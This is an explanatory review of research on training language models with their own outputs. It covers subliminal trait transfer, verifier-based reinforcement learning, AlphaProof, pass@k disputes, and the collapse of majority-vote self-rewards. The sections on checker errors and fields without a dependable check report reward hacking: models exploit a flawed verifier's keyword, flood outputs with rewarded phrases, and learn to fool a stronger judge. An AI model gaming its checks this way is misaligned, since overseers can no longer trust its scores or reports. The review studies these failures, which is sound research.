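Filters usually judge one text at a time, so a million good but nearly identical texts could all pass. Niklaus and colleagues found a case where this may have mattered when they compared 1,000 mathematical word problems from Qwen3 1.7B with 1,000 from SmolLM2. Every text from Qwen3 had the required problem and solution, but 115 began with the same introduction. Only 68% of SmolLM2's texts had complete solutions, yet no opening appeared more than three times and student models learned more from them. A filter for completeness would have favoured the less useful generator. Variety may not explain the difference in learning, because the two generators differ in other ways and Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relation between the variety of generated text and later scores.

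Using several generators may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 language models using requests that have many good answers. They asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Suppose ten models each use a favourite theme in 60% of their texts. If the favourites all differ, and no model uses another's, each theme appears in 6% of the combined collection. If the models share a favourite, it appears in 60% of the collection, and adding more models with the same favourite doesn't lower that share.

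Jiang and colleagues also found that automatic judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of several good answers they preferred. A judge that applies the same preferences to every text could therefore make a collection more uniform while its average quality score rises. The study did not test what happens when other models train on this text, so it identifies a risk to recursive training but not how large the damage would be.

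### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated text can also carry traits unrelated to its content, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues named subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that title. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

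A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start with, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's parameters after it acquires the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. Now let the student take one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size η, its parameters change by

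d = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

Δᵀd = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This is not guaranteed for a student with different starting parameters, because it has a different J. The calculation covers one small step on exact outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled text.

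Self-training is more exposed to this effect than rephrasing by an unrelated model, because the model that writes the text and the model that learns from it almost always share a starting point. The effect might also help explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text and that of its close relative, but Alemohammad and colleagues did not test this.

Later work suggests that the transfer is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

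Checking answers for correctness may not be enough to make them safe to train on. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a model with harmful tendencies write solutions to school mathematics problems, and they discarded those that were wrong or showed signs of the harmful behaviour. A student model trained on the remaining solutions still acquired some of those tendencies.

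## Experiments in which an outside check selects the model's answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check an answer without knowing how to find it. When a model trains on its own answers and a verifier decides which ones to use, the loop is open because the verifier can add new information. Models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming this way. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn to solve new problems or only become more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

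### Generating, checking and training

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version of this approach for language models, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. The model is given questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning and an answer to each. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tune the model on them, and have the new version try the questions again. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The hint lets the model learn from questions it could not solve, but it gives the model much more information than whether its answer was right or wrong.

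Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also makes use of the failures. As Gupta and Joshi recount in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, the method became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. An algorithm called GRPO then gives each answer the weight

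A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets a weight of about +2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4.

DeepSeek also applied this method to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward usually depends only on the final answer or on whether a program passes its tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other possible signals, including whether a proof is valid and the score from a simulator.

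### When correct answers are rare

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the model can then learn from that answer. With eight attempts, the chance is only about 8%. If the model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of a correct answer in 100 attempts is about 1%. If it never solves the problem, extra attempts cannot help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

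A similar calculation shows what perfect selection can do. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a problem, and let s be the total probability of all correct answers. A model that exactly learned the distribution of accepted answers would give each correct answer the probability

q(y) = p(y) / s

and each wrong answer a probability of zero. With s at 1%, every correct answer becomes 100 times as likely, but an answer that had no chance before still has none.

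This limit applies to each problem separately. The model uses the same parameters to answer every problem, so training on problems it sometimes solves can also change its answers to harder ones. If it starts to solve some of those, it can learn from these new successes in the next round.

The writer Gwern explains in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* why such training can help even when it adds little information. A model that generates n answers and trains on the best one learns to do in a single attempt what previously took n attempts. Gwern's example is a language model trained on games played by the chess engine Stockfish, which gets the results of a long search without having to carry out the search itself.

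A model with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts on average to find a correct answer. If training raises the rate to 50%, it needs two, and the developer can use the saved computation on harder problems. AlphaZero learned from its own searches in much the same way. Gwern notes that a chess program can correct even its systematic errors by searching further. But a language model that picks among its own attempts can correct such errors only if some of those attempts avoid them and the check identifies which ones do.

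### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics, combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes its training.

People have written relatively little mathematics in Lean, so the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into formal statements. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model turned about 1 million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so it could learn from a valid proof even when the translation was wrong or the statement was false.

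*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilt a system of this kind with open data and code, closely following AlphaProof's search. At each step, the prover receives the goals left to prove and proposes a tactic, a command such as "use induction". Lean carries out the tactic and returns either an error or a list of new goals. Induction, for example, leaves two goals: to prove the statement for the first number, and to prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

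In Kripner and Straka's system, a single network proposes the tactics and estimates how much work each goal still requires. The search uses both to decide which branches to explore. A finished proof receives a reward of −d, where d is the number of levels in its tree of goals, so shorter proofs receive higher rewards. The system stores the successful proofs and trains the network on them.

It also chooses problems by difficulty. After a number of attempts at a theorem, it selects that theorem less often if the prover has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it. The prover therefore spends more of its time on theorems it proves only sometimes, where each check provides more information.

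AlphaProof trained for weeks on millions of problems before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. During the contest, it generated variations of each problem and trained on those it could prove until it found a full solution to the original.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Students have two sessions of 4.5 hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand.

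The full account of AlphaProof appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that AlphaProof beat earlier AI systems on past competition problems, and that its developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

AlphaProof shows that a loop of search and checking can work in a field much richer than chess. But Lean only checked the proofs; mathematicians and teachers had written the million original problems, and the network had already learned from human text.

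Later provers have scored higher, though often with more help from pretraining. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Kripner and Straka's small prover solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate problems, within 16 attempts. They cite 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which uses a large language model. The gap does not show how much self-training contributed, because the large model learned far more in pretraining.

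Correct answers are much harder to identify without formal proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The project marked 200 AI-written solutions as correct or incorrect, and only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct".

### Whether the training adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that this kind of training only improves reliability. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

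The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming problems and in problems that included images.

For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

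| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve some problems at all.

Yue and colleagues found signs of such a loss during training. In one run, the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. On AIME, an American competition for school students, the original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

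Distillation, by contrast, produced a model that beat the original model at every value of k tested. The distilled model learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which could include steps it would not have found itself, whereas reinforcement learning could only reward steps the model had already tried.

Researchers at Nvidia replied in a 2025 paper, *ProRL*, that much longer training on varied tasks can produce solutions that the original model does not find even with the most attempts they allowed it. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

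*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can make a model better at simple steps it already knows, so that it can combine them into solutions that in practice it did not produce before. Suppose a problem requires ten steps, and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in about 35% of attempts.

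### Which choices make the difference

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the parts of the answers that account for the improvement. They compared the word or part of a word to which Qwen3-4B gave the highest probability at each point, before and after reinforcement learning. Wherever these differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice, and the original model wrote the rest. The table shows accuracy with one attempt on 120 AIME problems.

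| How the answer was produced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the original's own top choice wherever the two differed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model's choices made up about 4% of the text but produced about 90% of its advantage over the original model. They also changed what the original model wrote after them, making its answers nearly twice as long, about as long as the trained model's.

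The result suggests that the original model could carry out most of each solution but made poor choices at a few important points. Zhang and colleagues also tested a way of sharpening the original model's answers without training. On MATH-500, an easier problem set, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. Training with a verifier therefore does more than reinforce the answers the model is already likely to give, because it can also promote correct answers to which the model assigns low probability. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the method without training also produced more unfinished and repetitive answers on AIME.

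Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve with less loss of variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The mixture runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts.

Some gains have little to do with the check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, whereas a Llama model did so for 3.8%. Another is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthened useful habits the model already had. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open,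 but the result weakens any claim about self-improvement that relies on this model and test.

### What pass@k can decide

A higher pass@k after training shows that the model can now solve problems in k attempts that it previously failed to solve in the same number. It cannot show that the original model could never solve them. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

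Pass@k can also count guesses as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand. They found at least one attempt with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that an original model solved.

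Judged by pass@k with unlimited attempts, almost no training would appear to teach anything. AlphaZero, for example, began with nearly random play, which has a tiny chance of producing any legal game, including a perfect one. Yue and colleagues recognise this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, up to about 1,000. The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a success must be at first for training that makes it common to count as teaching a new ability.

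Pass@k matters in practice for recursive training because a model can learn in the next round only from solutions to problems it has solved at least once. The loop can continue if training enlarges that set of problems, but if training shrinks it, as Yue and colleagues observed, the loop will run out of new solutions even though the model's average score is still rising.

### When the checker is wrong

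All these methods assume that the check is correct. The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed show that different kinds of checker tend to make different mistakes.

| Checker | Common mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an answer key | Rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form | 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct |
| Program tests | Accept programs that are wrong | An attacker could pass the tests with a known wrong fix on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems |
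| Proof checker | Accepts a proof of a statement that does not express the intended problem | Some statements in formal benchmarks were true for trivial reasons |
| Language model as judge | Accepts wrong or empty answers | One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 |

The software around a reliable checker can also fail. Kripner and Straka found that an interface for working with Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They now convert every finished proof into ordinary Lean code and check it again.

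Repairing the checks can create new mistakes. When language models wrote replacement tests for software problems, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the known correct solution.

A checker with a low error rate can still let mostly wrong answers into the training data if correct answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are right, about 95% of the accepted answers will be right. If only 1% are right, the checker accepts 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones in every 1,000, so about 15% of the accepted answers are right. Filtering therefore works worst on the hard problems from which the model would learn most.

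Reinforcement learning can tolerate many random errors, because it compares answers with one another. If the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

In the example above, J is 0.85. As long as J is above zero, right answers still get more reward on average, and the errors mainly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were wrong, which the formula does not predict.

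Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one controlled test, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. A flaw that worked only half the time did not have this effect. In another study, a judge gave credit for phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

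In the controlled test, using a reliable checker at every tenth training step still left the model open to the worst failures. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that the faulty checker rewarded.

A verifier can also get worse as the model it checks gets better. One verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with under 1% for the easiest quarter. This verifier was not part of a training loop, so nobody knows how much the same decline would affect training.

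Even when a check judges the final answer correctly, it may not reward good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether another model could work out the answer from the written reasoning, and whether the reasoning affected the answer. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee either. A model trained this way may get better at answering without producing explanations that its successor could reliably learn from.

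Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Fields without a dependable check

Skills learned from checkable problems might carry over to fields such as medicine or writing, where no program can determine whether an answer is good, but training can also damage a model's other abilities. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with faulty verdicts. The researchers did nothing to correct the faulty verdicts, so the result is not typical, but it shows that gaining skill in one field can weaken a model in another.

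Where an outside check is missing, researchers have also tried substituting a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain. A language model then judges whether an answer contains each item. On medical questions, a weak judge wrongly credited answers with 10.3% of the items they lacked. As training continued, the share of new credits that were mistaken grew from 39% to 65%.

A stronger judge avoided this growth in errors, but when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had become better at meeting the rubric's requirements, but the rubric did not cover everything that made an answer good, and a more accurate judge cannot correct that omission.

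Creative writing has a similar difficulty. In one study, researchers trained a model with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The model also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard, and it won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test. A high score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the writing has improved.

Another approach needs no judge: the model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to a reference answer. This works for answers that a simple program could not compare. On general questions, the reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model used as a checker. The reward is still too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference, and the method works only where someone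 has already supplied a good answer.

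## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

A model can supply its own reward when nobody has written an answer key or a test. It can answer a question many times and reward the most common answer, reward the answers it gives with the most confidence, or grade each answer against written criteria. People usually still write the questions, but the rest of the training needs little human input.

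In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained on the rewrites. A model also compared pairs of answers under such principles, and Anthropic used its choices to train a separate model that supplied the reward for further training. People wrote the principles, and Anthropic still used human ratings of how helpful the answers were.

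In 2024, researchers at Meta tested self-rewarding language models. Their model graded its own answers out of five, and they trained it to favor those with the highest grades. The new version then wrote and graded the next round's answers. The researchers reported gains over successive rounds but relied heavily on GPT-4 to measure them.

Agreement and confidence are easier to study because researchers can withhold the correct answers to mathematics problems during training and use them afterwards to count how many of the model's judgments were right.

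### Agreement and confidence

Majority voting became popular with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model makes N attempts at each question, y₁ to y_N. If a(y) is the final answer of attempt y, the reward is

r(y) = 1 if a(y) is the most frequent answer among a(y₁), …, a(y_N), and 0 otherwise

Training then proceeds as it would with a verifier's scores. The method requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it does not extend easily to essays or contracts.

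Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a question and the majority answer is taken as correct. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. With 65 attempts, these figures become about 95% and 5%. Adding attempts therefore makes the majority more accurate on questions the model usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. On average, training on the majority answers pushes the model towards the answer it already gave most often to each question.

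Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. They can be used on any text, but they favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

### Why these rewards sharpen

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority voting leads for a single question. They assume that each update seeks the highest reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible update changes it to

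p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether it is right or wrong.

He and colleagues prove that p, the probability of the majority answer, converges to 1 if that answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. The different solutions that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities. The gap between p and 1 shrinks by a factor of about e^(1/β) per update, although real training takes only one step towards each optimum and can be slower. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards and conclude that all these methods strengthen the model's existing preferences.

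In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. On two problems the top answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition tests. With further training, the model's votes became more unanimous, so the reward kept rising, but its test scores fell. The researchers tuned four settings for each of five rewards. Performance eventually fell with nearly every combination, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

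The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities that are far from equal | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Likely tokens, and few of them | Answers became too short |
| Low entropy | Tokens about which the model is certain | Answers filled up with repetition |

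Multiplying token probabilities favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens would remove that preference, but the model could score well on the entropy rewards, which do average, by repeating predictable words.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting, and the model improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers received full reward because all the attempts agreed. The researchers published these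 two examples but did not count how many questions the model answered with 0.

A model in this state cannot easily leave it, because attempts with equal rewards all get a weight of zero.

Rahman and colleagues saw lasting gains from majority voting only in a model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Llama-3.2-3B at first failed to learn from majority voting, but could do so after fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with correct worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help. Training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning made the gains larger. The success of self-judgement therefore depended largely on data that the model had not produced.

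In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to wrong votes. In three Qwen3 models, the share of votes that were correct fell steadily before the test scores dropped. When the researchers left out the questions with wrong votes, training remained stable. They needed the true answers to find those questions, so the experiment identifies a cause of the collapse but doesn't provide a way to train when no answers exist.

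### Learning from wrong votes

Wrong votes do not always do harm. In one study, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the votes was correct, but the model had improved on two competition tests and had not collapsed.

They also trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the confidence reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Two other problems changed from wrong to right each time. These two were a favourable choice because they had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier test on 25 problems.

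*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each update to the model adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes.

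Suppose 400 correct votes each produce a change of length 1 to the model, with a component of 0.15 in a shared direction. Those components add up to 60, while 400 errors of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to only about √400, or 20. The shared part grows in proportion to the batch size and the errors grow with its square root, so a larger batch favours the correct direction. If the errors also share a direction, a larger batch doesn't help.

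Purely random errors only shorten the update, on average by the same factor J that applies to a faulty checker. Reversing 30% of the verdicts at random makes J 0.4, so the update keeps its direction but has 40% of its length. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this for error rates up to 30%. When they instead reversed the same share of verdicts on the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its original direction.

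Real votes gave results much like those in the random case. In five models from the Qwen and Llama families, updates from majority votes and from true answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimated that the update from the votes would still make right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

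Learning across questions also explains how a model can pass the limit that sharpening sets for each question separately. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, but this is weak evidence because random rewards also brought a large gain for the same model on the same test. Wilson and colleagues' own training run provides better evidence. Problems outside the training set whose majority answer was wrong gained a correct majority about three times as often as they would from fresh sampling alone.

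Their comparison leaves out questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because true answers give no update there. Majority voting can still reward a common wrong answer when all the attempts are wrong. The match held at each checkpoint they examined, but the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Wilson and colleagues found that the first updates from votes pointed in the right direction, but Rahman and colleagues found that longer training with majority votes made the model worse at mathematics.

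### Why more problems can make things worse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The model did not collapse on sets of up to 128 problems, but it did on sets of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeated runs. Training on 40 competition problems without their answers raised scores on those problems and on another test.

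The researchers suggest that training on a small set of problems is stable because it changes the model only locally. With 32 problems, the model's answers moved about half as far from the original model's as they did with 512. Another likely reason is that the votes on a small set soon become unanimous, leaving the model little to learn from. If so, this stability would not help a loop that is meant to keep improving.

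Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for the collapse with larger sets. Suppose every question has the possible answers A and B, and the model takes three votes on each. If p is the probability of A, the average push towards A is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

On half the questions p is 60%, and on the other half it is 40%. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. Suppose random noise makes A slightly more likely on every question, raising p to 62% and 42%. The pushes become about +0.057 and −0.039, which no longer cancel, so parameters that affect all the questions move towards A and increase the imbalance further.

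If the model is more certain, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a small shift towards A produces a net push back towards B. In this example, the imbalance grows only while both probabilities are between about 21% and 79%.

The number of questions matters because each question receives only a share of the training. With N questions, each one moves towards certainty at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the parameters they share collect the pushes from all of them. A larger set leaves the questions undecided for longer and gives the imbalance more time to grow. Ding estimates that collapse begins at about

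N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared influence on each question, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ reduces the critical number to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

This would explain why a model answers 0 to unrelated questions. It could also explain how Wilson and colleagues' result can hold early in training but fail later, since errors that nearly cancel at first may start to point in the same direction.

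Ding tested the theory in simulations and in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction from the transformer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But predictions based on the transformer's initial state were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. With a reward for an even spread of answers, a different shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell. Nobody has yet tested the theory in a large language model.

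### Predicting the collapse

The time a model takes to collapse may indicate how much it would gain from training with true answers. For seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, He and colleagues measured the Model Collapse Step, which they define as the first step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote reward falls below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, this step ranged from 14 to 195, and models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning.

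The collapse test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with true answers. Someone has to compare the rewards with the correct ones to find the collapse step, so the test as defined depends on true answers, although He and colleagues say it needs none. The relationship is also only a rough guide, because it is based on seven models.

### Checking instead of voting

A model may judge its answers better when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination can take many tries, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether the solution was correct.

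The accuracy of these judgements dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Both models did better than with an entropy reward. A version of the smaller model that had already learned to follow instructions began above 60% and ended above 80%. That version worked with two checking prompts, but the version without that training worked with only one.

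He and colleagues classify this reward as external, since the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is correct. But the model itself judged the solutions, so the reward added no new information. The model used extra computation to apply arithmetic it already knew. The result is encouraging for tasks that the model can check reliably, but Countdown solutions are unusually easy to check, and a calculator could have checked them.

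### Using the model's answer as a hint

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own answers without treating them as correct. The model writes a question and a worked solution from a topic name. A student copy of the model answers the question without seeing the solution. A teacher copy, which sees the solution, gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's.

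The method keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer when it solves the question afresh and when it solves a paraphrase. It also discards questions that the student already answers as expected every time.

The table gives results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with and without written reasoning before the answer. MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, GPQA covers graduate-level science, HellaSwag covers everyday situations and GSM8K covers school mathematics.

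| Test | Before, no reasoning | After, no reasoning | Before, with reasoning | After, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5% | 47.7% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| GPQA | 28.8% | 32.8% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| HellaSwag | 48.7% | 56.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| GSM8K | Not tested | Not tested | 72.7% | 80.9% |

The 10.2-point gain on MMLU came when the model answered without reasoning. The original model already scored 69.9% with reasoning, so much of the gain may come from learning to give directly the answers it could already work out. The 8.2-point gain on GSM8K is harder to explain this way. Sick and colleagues accept that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

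Using the solution as a hint made a large difference. On MMLU without reasoning, fine-tuning directly on the same generated solutions added only 0.8 points, and rewarding agreement with the generated answers lowered the score by 0.2.

The method also improved the model when most of the generated answers were wrong. Sick and colleagues turned off both filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones. The model still finished 3.3 points above its starting score on MMLU, while direct fine-tuning left it 4.4 points below. The teacher can disregard an implausible hint. But the method gained 3.1 points even when the teacher received no hint, so the model may have learned little from the mostly wrong answers.

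Gains in one subject sometimes came with losses in another. The model's score on MATH-500 fell from 56.5% to 51.6% after it trained on topics from MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The score fell to 48.0% with topics from only MMLU and HellaSwag, but rose to 64.1% with topics from MMLU and GSM8K. People chose the topics, and their choice affected whether the model got worse at MATH-500.

The gains also stopped early. MMLU accuracy was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both 12 and 20. Each round used 285 questions, for a total of 5,700 over 20 rounds. That is too short a run to show whether accuracy would hold, rise or fall over hundreds of rounds. The most stable majority-voting run by He and colleagues collapsed only after about 1,000 steps, and someone who stopped it at step 600 could have missed the collapse. Sick and colleagues identified seven rounds as the best stopping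 point by testing on MMLU, and they leave open how to choose one without an answer key.

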